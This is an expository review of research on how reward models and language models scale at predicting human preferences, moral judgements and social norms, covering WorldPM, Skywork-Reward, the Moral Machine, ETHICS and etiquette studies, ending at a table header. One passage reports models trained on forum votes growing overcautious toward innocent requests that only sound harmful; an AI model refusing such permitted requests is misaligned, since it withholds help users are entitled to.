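In *WorldPM*, the largest published test of this kind, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one and showed each model every pair only once.

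Few of these pairs have obvious moral content. In one, a user asks how to make a typesetting program recognise custom C++ keywords, and the two answers have 14 and 4 votes. In a preliminary test with 800,000 pairs from each source, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on StackExchange correctly predicted 62.8% of chatbot users' choices. The same model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics site correctly predicted 62.9%. What carries over from mathematics to ordinary conversation is more likely to be a preference for correct or clear answers than for kind ones.

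Wang and colleagues measured the Bradley–Terry loss on three kinds of test as training went on.

| Kind of test | What the model has to do | Loss as training data grew |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Reject polished responses that contain a factual error, miss the point or leave something out | Fell along a power law at all three sizes |
| Objective | Prefer correct responses in programming, mathematics and science, or ones that follow instructions | 1.5B: no useful progress; 7B: fell on some tests and rose on others; 72B: fell consistently |
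| Subjective | Predict the preferences of chatbot users, trained annotators or GPT-4 | Soon levelled off or rose |

The 7B and 72B models had similar losses on the subjective tests too. The 7B model's loss also rose on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and on a programming test, both of which have checkable answers. A rising loss curve therefore does not show that a task is subjective or moral, and these results do not show that models can learn facts by scaling but not human judgement.

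The 72B model's training loss dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had found a more general way to represent preferences. They report it for a single training run, so we can't tell whether the drop would happen again, or whether it would come at the same point.

The safety tests come closer to moral judgement. On one test of harmlessness, the loss fell for the 1.5B model, levelled off for the 7B model and rose for the 72B model. A second test separated harmful requests from innocent ones that only sound harmful. The models improved on the harmful requests and then levelled off, but their loss on the innocent ones rose late in training. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models became too cautious, for example about questions on weapons in computer games.

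### Why a loss can rise

Disagreement between people limits how low both the loss and the error can go. A model close to that limit would have a nearly flat curve, but the limit does not explain why a loss would rise.

The forum-trained models also don't seem to have been stopped by a floor set by users' disagreements. A 7B model trained on two million forum pairs predicted 63.1% of chatbot users' choices. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B WorldPM model on about 800,000 pairs from a general preference dataset, it predicted 66.0%, and the 72B version reached 68.3%. The users' disagreements were the same in each case, so there was still something to learn that the first model had not learned from forum votes.

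Growing overconfidence could raise the loss. If a model ranks 63% of pairs correctly and the two scores in each pair always differ by 0.53, its average loss is 0.66. If training increases every difference to 2 without changing any ranking, the loss rises to 0.87. A researcher looking only at the loss would think the model had become worse at recognising what people prefer.

The remaining explanation is that the preferences in the training data differ from those in the tests. Suppose forum voters favour short answers and chatbot users favour long ones. More forum data would then train the model to choose the short answer more reliably, which would increase its loss on the users' choices.

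Wang and colleagues found good evidence of such a mismatch when they used WorldPM to choose responses. For each question, a chatbot wrote 256 responses, WorldPM picked one, and an AI judge evaluated it. On Arena Hard, whose judge was told to favor helpful, relevant and concise responses, results kept improving until WorldPM had trained on about 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, whose judge had to pick the best response "from a human perspective", the 72B model did best after only 0.6 million pairs. As training went on, WorldPM chose shorter responses, which helped on Arena Hard but hurt on AlpacaEval, where the judge tended to reward length.

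### Removing the effect of length and formatting

To measure how much style mattered, Wang and colleagues combined two quantities for each pair of responses. One was the difference between WorldPM's scores. The other was the difference in style, which they measured by length and by the number of lists, headings and bold passages. They then chose the weights that best predicted people's choices:

combined difference = α × score difference + β × style difference

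They compared the loss from this formula with the loss when β was zero. The second term then accounts for any benefit from a general preference for long or heavily formatted responses, so models no longer gain or lose much by sharing that preference. The weight α also rescales the scores, which largely removes the effect of uniform overconfidence.

Correcting for style hardly changed the results for trained annotators, who had followed detailed guidelines. It made a large difference for chatbot users and for GPT-4, and the difference grew with model size and training. After the correction, the 72B model did better than the 7B model except on GPT-4's choices, where it remained slightly behind. So the larger model had learned more about what people prefer, but differences in style had hidden this.

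More training data did not help even after the correction. Wang and colleagues leave this as an open question but suspect that forum voters and the test judges also differ in other ways. That is plausible, since length and formatting are only the easiest parts of style to count, and others, such as tone, could matter just as much.

The results were more encouraging after fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 72B model on about 7,000 human comparisons, with and without WorldPM training first. It predicted 65.5% of chatbot users' choices with WorldPM and 62.2% without. More WorldPM training also tended to improve the fine-tuned results, although the subjective scores fluctuated. The model had therefore learned something useful about people's preferences from the forum votes, but it needed some examples of the target preferences to apply it well.

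### Slow progress on short answers

Forum voters tended to prefer longer answers, and the models learned this tendency quickly. Wang and colleagues found that early in training, a model was right on 82% of the forum test pairs where voters preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those where they preferred the shorter one. With more training data, accuracy on the longer-preferred pairs stayed roughly level, while accuracy on the shorter-preferred pairs rose slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data.

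The model's choices also depended more on length than the voters' did, although this dependence weakened with training and size. The model first learned a rule that usually works, then gradually learned when it fails. Models could learn moral judgements in a similar way. The classifiers trained on Moral Stories apparently learned that moral actions have pleasant consequences, and a model with that shortcut would need many examples of good deeds that end badly to unlearn it. A single curve for all cases would hide slow progress on these exceptions, so researchers should plot the exceptions separately.

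Wang and colleagues also argue that forum votes which look like noise express real preferences, but their experiment can't distinguish careless voters from voters with different tastes. They trained a new model only on pairs where the votes contradicted another preference model's rankings. The new model correctly predicted 37 to 38% of chatbot users' choices, well below the 50% they would expect from random labels. This would happen even if every original vote were random, because training only on votes that contradict a preference model consistently trains the new model to reverse that model's rankings.

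### Preferences and correctness in the same models

A different set of training data produced steady improvement in predicting people's choices. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started with 40 million preference pairs from public sources. People carefully checked a small part of the data, and language models used those judgements to guide their checks of the rest, which left 26 million pairs. The table shows how well four of the resulting models predicted chatbot users' choices and how well they preferred correct answers to incorrect ones.

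| Parameters | Chatbot users' choices | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 65.3% | 68.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 67.6% | 70.5% |
| 4 billion | 69.5% | 74.7% |
| 8 billion | 70.6% | 75.1% |

This comparison is useful because both columns use the same models, training data and scoring rule. Between the smallest and largest models, the error fell from 34.7% to 29.4% on users' choices and from 31.7% to 24.9% on correctness. If both error floors are zero, the model-size exponents are 0.064 and 0.093, so preferences seem to scale more slowly. But if disagreement between users creates a 10% floor for their choices, both exponents are 0.093. Chatbot users may well disagree that much, in which case these results give no reason to think that preferences need a different kind of learning.

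The training data mattered at least as much as size. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, an earlier preference model, has over 100 times as many parameters as the smallest Skywork model but predicted slightly fewer of the users' choices (64.2%). Liu, Zeng and colleagues attribute their results to careful data selection as well as the amount of data.

A smooth scaling curve also doesn't guarantee that a model is learning what people prefer. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports that loss falls along a power law as model size and compute grow. But that loss measures how well a model can tell different chatbots' responses apart, which could improve without the model learning which chatbot people like.

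### How much more comparisons improve a chatbot

Preference models are usually used to improve chatbots, and the benefit can grow slowly even when the preferences are perfectly consistent. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a large preference model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its choices. They then used each small model to select or encourage better responses, and measured the improvement with the large model's scores.

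The improvement grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, provided the chatbot could move far enough from its original behaviour. This formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the results. Ignoring constants, increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 would make the improvement only about 25% larger.

Aouad and colleagues explain this by treating the quality of each response as a random draw from a bell curve. Comparing responses helps a developer find the best of them. The best of m draws exceeds the average by about σ√(2 ln m), where σ is the standard deviation. This grows very slowly with m because exceptional responses are rare. In the theory, random mistakes in the comparisons change the size of the improvement but not the way it grows. Since the experiment had a single judge, conflicts between people's values cannot have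 caused the slow growth. A developer who sees a chatbot improve slowly with more human feedback therefore can't conclude that the feedback concerns something unusually hard to learn.

### Reward models tested on moral datasets

None of these curves measures moral judgement directly. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 existing models on ETHICS, Moral Stories and several tests of safety and social bias. For Moral Stories, they gave each model a situation and a person's intention, but not the norm, and checked whether it scored the moral action and its consequence higher than the immoral ones. The table shows six of the models. RewardBench is a standard test of reward models that covers conversation, reasoning and safety.

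| Model | Parameters | RewardBench | ETHICS | Moral Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM | 7 billion | 83.2 | 72.1% | 95.1% |
| InternLM2 | 7 billion | 87.6 | 75.1% | 88.0% |
| InternLM2 | 20 billion | 90.6 | 75.6% | 87.9% |
| Skywork (2024) | 8 billion | 92.8 | 71.8% | 91.3% |
| INF-ORM | 70 billion | 95.0 | 70.3% | 89.8% |
| WorldPM | 72 billion | – | 71.7% | 69.2% |

Among the 24 models with RewardBench scores, those that scored higher on RewardBench generally did better on the moral tests. The rank correlation was 0.78 for ETHICS and 0.76 for Moral Stories. But 11 of the 24 were chatbots, whose preferences Ghazaryan and Dönmez inferred from the probabilities the chatbots gave to responses. Among the 13 dedicated reward models, the correlations fell to 0.53 and 0.28, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

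Size alone did not help much either. The two InternLM2 models are from the same family, and one is nearly three times as large as the other, but they scored almost the same on both moral tests. WorldPM did far worse on Moral Stories than models a tenth of its size, which suggests that 15 million votes on mostly technical answers are a poor substitute for preferences about how a chatbot should behave. But Wang and colleagues intended WorldPM as a starting point for fine-tuning, and this test used it without any. The high scores on Moral Stories also call for some caution, since a model could earn many of them by preferring pleasant endings.

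The ETHICS scores depend heavily on how the researchers posed the task. For commonsense morality, they asked whether "the following action" was morally acceptable, then scored a description of an action as if it were the response. Whether or not the action is moral, its description is a strange reply to a yes-or-no question. About half of their pairs also put together two unrelated stories. So they ran a second test that used only closely matched short scenarios and asked for a description of a morally acceptable action.

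On these matched pairs, INF-ORM scored 39.4% with the original question and 99.6% with the new one. The smaller, 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 56.8% and 97.6%. Both build on Llama 3.1 and have related training data, so they make a fairly good comparison of sizes. The larger model looked much worse with the original question but made about a sixth as many mistakes with the new one. Long forum stories remained hard for both. Given one acceptable and one unacceptable story, INF-ORM gave the acceptable one the higher score 66% of the time and the Skywork model 58%, where guessing would give 50%.

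Better reward models were not consistently less prejudiced. In one test, models chose between a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of a short text. Across the 24 models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to avoid stereotypes about race (a correlation of 0.56) and religion (0.52) more, but not stereotypes about gender (−0.37, which could be chance). Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 clearly preferred gender stereotypes and none clearly preferred the anti-stereotypical continuations.

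Avoiding stereotypes could also lead a model to favour irrelevant text. In 56% of cases, the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 model preferred an irrelevant sentence to a stereotypical one that fitted the text, although this tendency disappeared when the researchers explicitly asked for a continuation. The correlations for race and religion vanished when Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared models only with others built on the same family of language models. The general quality of their reward models alone therefore does not explain why some families were less prejudiced about race and religion.

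## Moral judgement scores compared across models of different size

The reward models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared differed in training data and design as well as in size, as do the models in most comparisons of finished models. Researchers give the same test to models that companies have already released and plot the scores against the number of parameters. This method is cheap, covers sizes that few researchers could afford to train, and shows whether the larger available models do better. It can't show how much of any improvement comes from size, because companies also change the training text, fine-tuning and design from one model to the next.

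A newer model can score higher than a larger, older one. Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, tested 12 open models on the duty part of ETHICS. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, scored 67%, while the older Llama 2, with 13 billion, scored 61%.

Confounding can also distort a scaling exponent. Suppose error falls as m^(−0.05) when only model size m grows, and as n^(−0.05) when only the amount of training text n grows. If developers train models with ten times the parameters on ten times as much text, error will fall as m^(−0.10) across their models. If a developer then built a larger model without adding text, error would fall only as m^(−0.05), half the expected exponent.

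### The Moral Machine measure

The largest comparison of this kind uses the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. Edmond Awad and colleagues published its results in 2018, covering 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

*The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) turned the dilemmas into text. In one, the car can carry on and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing on a red signal, or swerve into a barrier and kill the man, woman and boy inside. The dilemmas vary nine factors. Six are the characters' species, age, sex, fitness, social status and number. The other three are whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally and whether the car has to swerve.

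The average marginal component effect measures how much each factor changes a model's choices. For age, it is the probability that the model spares a group when the group is young minus the probability when it is elderly, averaged over everything else in the dilemmas. If a model spares the young in 75% of the dilemmas that set young against old, the effect is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The effect is 0 if the model ignores age and 1 if it always spares the young.

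Takemoto then measured how far each model was from the human averages:

distance = √(sum over the nine factors of (model's effect − human effect)²)

If there were only two factors, with human effects of 0.5 for age and 0.6 for species, a nearly indifferent model with effects of 0.2 for both would have a distance of 0.5. A model that always spared the young and always spared people over pets would have a larger distance, 0.64, even though it agrees with the human majority every time. The score therefore depends on whether a model's preferences are as mild as people's are on average, as well as on whether it prefers the same options. GPT-4 shared many human preferences but held several of them more strongly than people did.

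The 2024 study covered only four models, too few for a scaling curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were closest to people, and Google's PaLM 2 was farthest away. Takemoto left out a fifth model, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, because it almost never chose either option. The distance measure cannot account for declining to choose, though that may be a reasonable response to such a question.

### A power law across 75 configurations

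Takemoto's 2026 study applied the same method to 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. Most answered 10,000 dilemmas, but those using extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, answered 5,000. Distance was proportional to size to the power −0.10 (standard error 0.01), so it fell by 21% for every tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, halving the distance takes 2^(1/0.10), or about a thousand, times the parameters. This multiple is sensitive to small errors in the exponent. It would be about 550 with an exponent of −0.11 and about 2,200 with −0.09.

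The power law explained half of the variation between models (an R² of 0.50). A logarithmic curve, in which each tenfold increase in size reduces the distance by the same amount instead of the same percentage, fitted nearly as well (an R² of 0.47). The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Takemoto fitted the power law to the logarithm of the distance and the other curve to the distance itself. The table shows how little the curves differ within the range of the data. Its power law comes from Takemoto's simplest fit that allows for differences between model families, and its logarithmic curve is an illustration that matches the power law at 1 billion and 1,000 billion parameters.

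| Parameters | Distance, power law | Distance, logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 10 billion | 1.11 | 1.16 |
| 100 billion | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 billion | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1 million billion | 0.37 | 0.04 |

Individual models typically differ from the fitted line by about 20 to 25%, several times the gap between the two curves at 10 or 100 billion parameters. We therefore can't tell from the data whether a vastly larger model would still be far from the human averages or almost match them. That scatter is about as large as the effect of a tenfold change in size, so knowing which of two models is larger helps only a little in choosing between them. Takemoto also reports that larger models cluster more tightly around the line.

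To separate the effect of size from other influences, Takemoto fitted statistical models that allowed each family its own starting level and slope. The exponent stayed between 0.10 and 0.12. Adding the release date did not improve the fit, which Takemoto takes as a sign that better training methods had contributed little. But 95% of the language models came out in 2024 or 2025, so the study was unlikely to detect gradual progress. One of the five "families" was also a mixed group of models other than DeepSeek, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The 75 configurations are not independent, because they include successive versions of one model, and the same model with reasoning switched on and off. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger than the standard error of 0.01.

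The sizes of the GPT and Claude models are estimates. Takemoto took them from *MEDEC* (2024), a paper about finding errors in medical notes, which lists about 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o and 175 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *MEDEC* collected such figures from public articles and says it "cannot vouch for their accuracy". If an estimate is wrong by a factor of three, the predicted distance for that model changes by only about 10%. However, random errors in the sizes would tend to make the fitted exponent too small, and if the sizes of one company's models were all overestimated or all underestimated, the exponent could be too small or too large.

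### Extended reasoning

Models that used extended reasoning were closer to the human averages, especially if they were small. Takemoto's fitted coefficients imply that reasoning reduced the distance by about 30% at 1 billion parameters, 20% at 10 billion, 9% at 100 billion and not at all at 1,000 billion.

The same coefficients give an exponent of 0.12 for ordinary models and about 0.06 for models that reason at length. The exponent is lower for reasoning models because the small ones started closer to people's judgements and had less room to improve, not because reasoning slows moral learning.

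### Whether slow scaling shows a fundamental constraint

Takemoto calls an exponent of 0.10 slow and says it suggests "fundamental computational constraints" on acquiring human-like moral intuitions. The evidence doesn't support this, mainly because the study has no non-moral comparison. Researchers could ask the same models to choose between pairs of flats that differ in rent, size and distance from work, then measure how far the models' preferences are from those of a large group of tenants. If that distance also fell as model size to the power −0.10, the slow rate would not be specific to morality. The Skywork reward models had a size exponent of 0.093 for recognising correct answers, assuming no error floor, but this is a different measure and so only a rough comparison.

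The exponent also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If Takemoto had left out the square root and reported the sum of squared differences, the exponent for the same models would have been 0.20. Ten times the parameters would then reduce the score by 37% instead of 21%, and halving the score would take 32 times the parameters instead of a thousand.

A floor on the distance could also make progress look slower than it is. People in the Moral Machine tended to spare fit characters over unfit ones and high-status characters over low-status ones. A company may well train its chatbot to treat such people equally, and a model that learned this perfectly would never match the human averages. If this kept every model at least 0.5 away from those averages, the reducible part of the distance would have fallen from 0.89 at 1 billion parameters to 0.21 at 1,000 billion. That gives an exponent of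 about 0.21, so halving the reducible part would take less than 30 times as many parameters.

Takemoto's result better supports the more modest conclusion that, among models from 2023 to 2025, larger ones tended to be closer to the human averages on these dilemmas. The overall trend shows no sign that models had to reach a critical size before this pattern appeared.

### What else the distance measures

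Even that trend may partly reflect skills unrelated to morality. In the 2024 study, PaLM 2 seemed to slightly prefer saving fewer people. When Takemoto asked why, it often answered, falsely, that its choice would result in fewer deaths. It gave the same reason when both groups were the same size. PaLM 2 had apparently miscounted or misread the dilemma, but the mistake was included in its distance from people as if it were a difference in values. If larger models count and read better, their distance will shrink even if they have learned nothing new about right and wrong.

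The format of the question may also affect small models' answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the 2024 experiment with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and got almost identical results. They then renamed the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", without changing the dilemmas. The model chose (B) nearly every time it gave a valid answer, and almost all of its apparent preferences reversed.

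Oh and Demberg traced part of the problem to how the 2024 study generated its dilemmas, which spread the characters unevenly between the two labels. Suppose "Case 1" spares the young group in 60% of the dilemmas about age. A model that always answers "Case 1" will spare the young 60% of the time and the elderly 40%, so it will seem to have a preference of 0.2 for the young. When Oh and Demberg balanced the labels, some models showed no clear preference on several factors. Small changes to the wording could still shift the preferences of every model they tested.

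The 2026 study used the 2024 methods for generating dilemmas and coding answers, and gave every model identical prompts. Part of its scaling curve could therefore reflect larger models being less affected by option labels. Repeating each dilemma with the options swapped and relabelled, then averaging the answers, would remove much of this effect. Until someone does this across the full range of model sizes, the exponent of 0.10 describes performance on the whole task, including reading, counting and answering in the required form.

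### Correlation with general ability

If reading and reasoning account for much of a model's score on a moral test, the models that do well on it should be the ones that do well on other tests. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured this with what they call the capabilities correlation. They calculated it in three steps:

1. Collect each model's scores on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense, and put all the tests on a common scale.
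2. Combine the 12 scores into one general-ability score, using the weights that make it vary most between models. Statisticians call this weighted sum the first principal component.
3. Rank the models by general ability and by their score on the moral test, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. It is 100% if the order is the same and −100% if it is reversed.

Ren and colleagues did this for 26 chat models, all long out of date. They also ranked models by training compute, which they could find or estimate for 21 of the 26. Larger models did not always score higher on general ability. For example, Falcon, with 40 billion parameters, scored lower than the newer Llama 3 with 8 billion.

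ETHICS had a correlation of 82.2% with general ability and 81.6% with training compute. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, and Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission exams. (On two tests of how models behave, by contrast, the more capable models tended to do worse.)

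ETHICS was about as closely related to general ability as a typical ability test was. Its correlation with a combined score from 12 ability tests was 82.2%. The combined score explained 70.8% of the variation in those tests, which implies that a typical test had a correlation of about √0.708, or 84%, with it. The 67.5% is a less suitable comparison because it relates single tests to each other, and each has quirks, many of which cancel out in a combined score. The match between 82.2% and 84% is rough, since the 84% is an ordinary correlation rather than a rank correlation and each ability test helped to define the combined score. With only 26 models, a 95% confidence interval for the ETHICS figure would also run from roughly 64% to 92%.

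This is good evidence that models became better at predicting ETHICS labels through the same advances that made them better at other tasks. If moral concepts needed a different kind of learning, a model could easily have been strong in mathematics and medicine but weak on ETHICS, and the rankings would have matched less well. We can't tell from the correlation why the rankings matched. Models may pick up moral knowledge from text alongside other knowledge, or ETHICS may mainly test careful reading, especially since its makers removed the questions people disagree on.

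A rank correlation also doesn't measure the scaling exponent. If five models were each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, their error rates might be 40%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 2.5% on one test, and 40%, 39%, 38%, 37% and 36% on another. Scores on both tests would have a rank correlation of 100% with compute, although the first improves quickly and the second hardly improves at all. The 81.6% correlation for ETHICS is consistent with either pattern. Ren and colleagues say that ETHICS scores rose steeply with general ability, but a slope in percentage points per unit of ability is not a scaling exponent.

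### How the prompt changes the effect of size

Exponents for particular model families can be estimated from the scores that Chakraborty and colleagues published. Their duty questions come from the hard test set of ETHICS and have two possible answers. In one prompt they asked only for the answer, and in another they told the model to reason from first principles before answering. The table shows how the error changed between the smaller and larger model in each pair, and the exponent for that pair if the error floor is zero.

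| Models compared | Error, answer only | Exponent | Error, first principles | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | 46.2% to 35.7% | 0.12 | 33.2% to 24.6% | 0.14 |
| Mistral 7B and Mistral Large 123B | 45.8% to 31.7% | 0.13 | 39.8% to 23.6% | 0.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B | 37.6% to 35.9% | 0.07 | 31.4% to 26.3% | 0.26 |
| Olmo 7B and Olmo 32B | 41.9% to 39.2% | 0.04 | 34.4% to 30.3% | 0.08 |

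The larger model did better in every case, but the exponent ranged from 0.04 to 0.26 on a single set of moral questions. For the two Qwen models, changing the prompt nearly quadrupled the exponent. An exponent estimated from two points is unreliable, and because the Qwen models differ in size only by a factor of two, small errors in their scores have a large effect on it. Even so, anyone who claims that moral judgement has one characteristic exponent would have to explain why the estimate varies so much with the wording of the question.

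The prompt reversed the effect of size on another dataset, Value Kaleidoscope, in which models judge whether a value such as autonomy supports or opposes an action. When Chakraborty and colleagues asked only for the answer, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model scored 75% and the 7-billion one 63%. With the first-principles prompt, the larger model scored 73% and the smaller one 79%. The ranking of the two Qwen models also reversed. Over all 12 models and four datasets, the first-principles prompt raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 percentage points, about the same as Llama 70B's lead over Llama 8B on the duty questions when both used that prompt.

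### When larger models move towards people, and away from them

Results are mixed for dilemmas about sacrifice and charity. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure two parts of utilitarian thinking. One is impartial beneficence, the view that we should help everyone equally, even when doing so leaves us worse off. One statement about this is that it is wrong to keep money we don't need if we could donate it to an effective cause. The other is instrumental harm, the willingness to hurt some people to help a larger number. Models rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. Marraffini and colleagues averaged the ratings over six versions of the instructions, some with the order of the options reversed, to cancel out biases like those Oh and Demberg found.

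The table compares three pairs of related models with a sample of 282 members of the public. It lists the larger model second in each pair.

| | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 5.58 | 3.22 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.21 | 2.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.49 | too inconsistent to report |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.43 | 2.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
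| Members of the public | 3.65 | 3.31 |

Marraffini and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to be closer to public opinion. This is true of impartial beneficence, which small models endorsed much more strongly than people did. But most models, large and small, rejected instrumental harm more firmly than the public, and larger models weren't reliably closer to the public on this measure. Mistral 7B almost matched the public, while its larger relative was more than a point away. Among the Claude models, the larger ones were closer.

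The larger Mistral model agreed less than the smaller one with both kinds of statement, which put its answers closer to the public's on one kind and further away on the other. Perhaps some small models agree more readily with whatever they read. Reversing the answer options would not remove that tendency, but adding statements that express the opposite views would help to detect it. Marraffini and colleagues could not fit a curve to scores against model size because companies had not published the sizes of many of the models.

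Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 somewhat newer models to rate how wrong 116 briefly described acts were, from 0 to 4. The descriptions came from a survey of a nationally representative sample of Americans, and most involved a breach of care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity or liberty. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models gave ratings farther from the American averages than the smaller and earlier ones did. They rated breaches of loyalty and authority as less serious, and breaches of care, fairness and liberty as more serious.

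Kirgis calls the results preliminary. They rest on a plot that compresses each model's ratings into two dimensions, and the category "larger and more capable" combines size with release date. Models from the same company also tended to cluster together, which suggests that fine-tuning explains part of the pattern. Kirgis offers loyalty as an example. In one description, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Developers train models to be honest, and a model trained this way may rate the joke as only slightly wrong.

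Larger models were closer to the human averages in the Moral Machine but farther from them in Kirgis's survey. The two results are compatible if companies train their models towards particular values and larger models learn those values more thoroughly. A larger model would then look better aligned where the company's values match the public's and worse where they differ. A study that measures only the distance from public opinion can't distinguish a model that has failed to learn what people think from one that has learned it but gives a different answer.

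Asking models to predict people's moral ratings, instead of giving their own, would help separate their knowledge of people's views from their own judgments. The results would still depend on which people the researcher chose. In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025), some large Llama models had near-zero or negative correlations with the moral views expressed in surveys in particular countries, while the smaller Gemma-9 matched many countries fairly well.

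## How well models predict social norms within and across cultures

Researchers have asked models to predict how people judge everyday etiquette, first in the United States and then in 90 societies. The models predicted American judgments very well but captured little of how judgments differ between societies. This contrast can test whether learning social norms requires only more data.

### American norms

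In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. They used ratings from 555 Americans, who had each judged 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). They then asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating Americans would give each scenario, and averaged its answers over five attempts.

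GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variation in the average ratings (R² = 0.89). They were also closer to the averages than any participant's ratings were. Participants could give only whole numbers, so the researchers repeated the comparison after rounding the models' estimates. GPT-4.5's estimates were still closer to the averages than the ratings of 553 of the 555 participants.

| Model | Average error (points) | People beaten | People beaten after rounding |
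|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-5 had a higher R² than GPT-4.5 (0.91) but also a larger average error. This can happen because R² measures only how closely the estimates rise and fall with people's ratings. A model that rated every scenario one point too high would have a perfect R² and an average error of one point.

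### Why a model can beat nearly everyone

Predicting an average rating better than individual people do is easier than it sounds, because each person's rating includes a personal deviation. Suppose five people rate singing on a bus 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The average is 4, because their deviations of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 cancel out, but the five people are on average 1.2 points away from it. A model that is always exactly one point off does worse here than the person who answered 4, but that person will be stricter or more lenient than the others about some other scenario. If people's deviations vary independently from one scenario to the next, the model will be more accurate than about 97% of people over 50 scenarios.

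In the real data, each average came from about 40 ratings and had a typical standard error of 0.32. This implies a standard deviation of about two points for individual ratings, so a typical person was roughly 1.6 points from the average. By the same rough calculation, GPT-4.5 was about as accurate as the average of six people's ratings, and Claude Sonnet 4 was about as accurate as the average of three.

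The models and the people also had different tasks. Strimling and colleagues asked the models to estimate the group's average rating, but asked the participants for their own views. A participant who doesn't mind belching on a date, but knows that most people do, would count as inaccurate for answering honestly. The researchers argue that a rating of appropriateness is already an estimate of a shared standard, but suggest that future studies give people the same task as the models.

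The study shows that models know the American consensus on etiquette well, since the R² values of 0.82 to 0.91 don't depend on the comparison with individuals. That comparison doesn't show that models understand etiquette better than people do. The models could still improve, because sampling error in the human averages alone would produce an average error of only about 0.26.

### Errors that models share

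GPT-4.5 made some large errors. It estimated 2.73 for reading in church, which people rated 6.43, and 3.02 for waving to a friend in one's own room, which people rated 7.72. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated reading in church too low, but GPT-5 rated it 1.62 points too high. Participants may have pictured someone reading a hymn or scripture, while the low estimates fit someone reading a novel. All four models overestimated how acceptable people find kissing at the movies and underestimated how acceptable they find mumbling there.

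Across all 555 scenarios, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. Chance errors in the human averages affect every model's score in the same way, but they would produce a correlation of only about 0.1. The rest probably comes from similar training text and similar ways of reading the scenarios. Shared errors limit the benefit of combining models. Averaging the estimates of four equally accurate models would halve the typical error if their errors were independent, but would reduce it by only about a fifth if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

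### Ninety societies

Several of the same researchers then tested whether models can predict how norms differ around the world. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used the Global Study of Everyday Norms, in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated everyday behaviour. The survey combined 15 behaviours with 10 situations to make 150 scenarios, rated on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The researchers asked four models to estimate the average rating in each society.

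Eriksson and colleagues measured the size and the pattern of the differences between societies separately. For each scenario, they calculated a size ratio by dividing the standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies by that of the survey averages. They measured the pattern by the correlation between the estimates and the survey averages across societies. If three societies rate an act −1, 0 and 1, a model that estimates −0.4, 0 and 0.4 has the pattern right (a correlation of 1) but makes the differences only 40% as large as they are (a size ratio of 0.4). If it estimates 1, 0 and −1 instead, the size ratio is 1 but the correlation is −1 because the pattern is reversed. The table shows both measures averaged over all scenarios, together with the correlation across scenarios within a society and the share of respondents the model beat.

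| Model | Size ratio | Correlation across societies | Correlation within a society | Respondents beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
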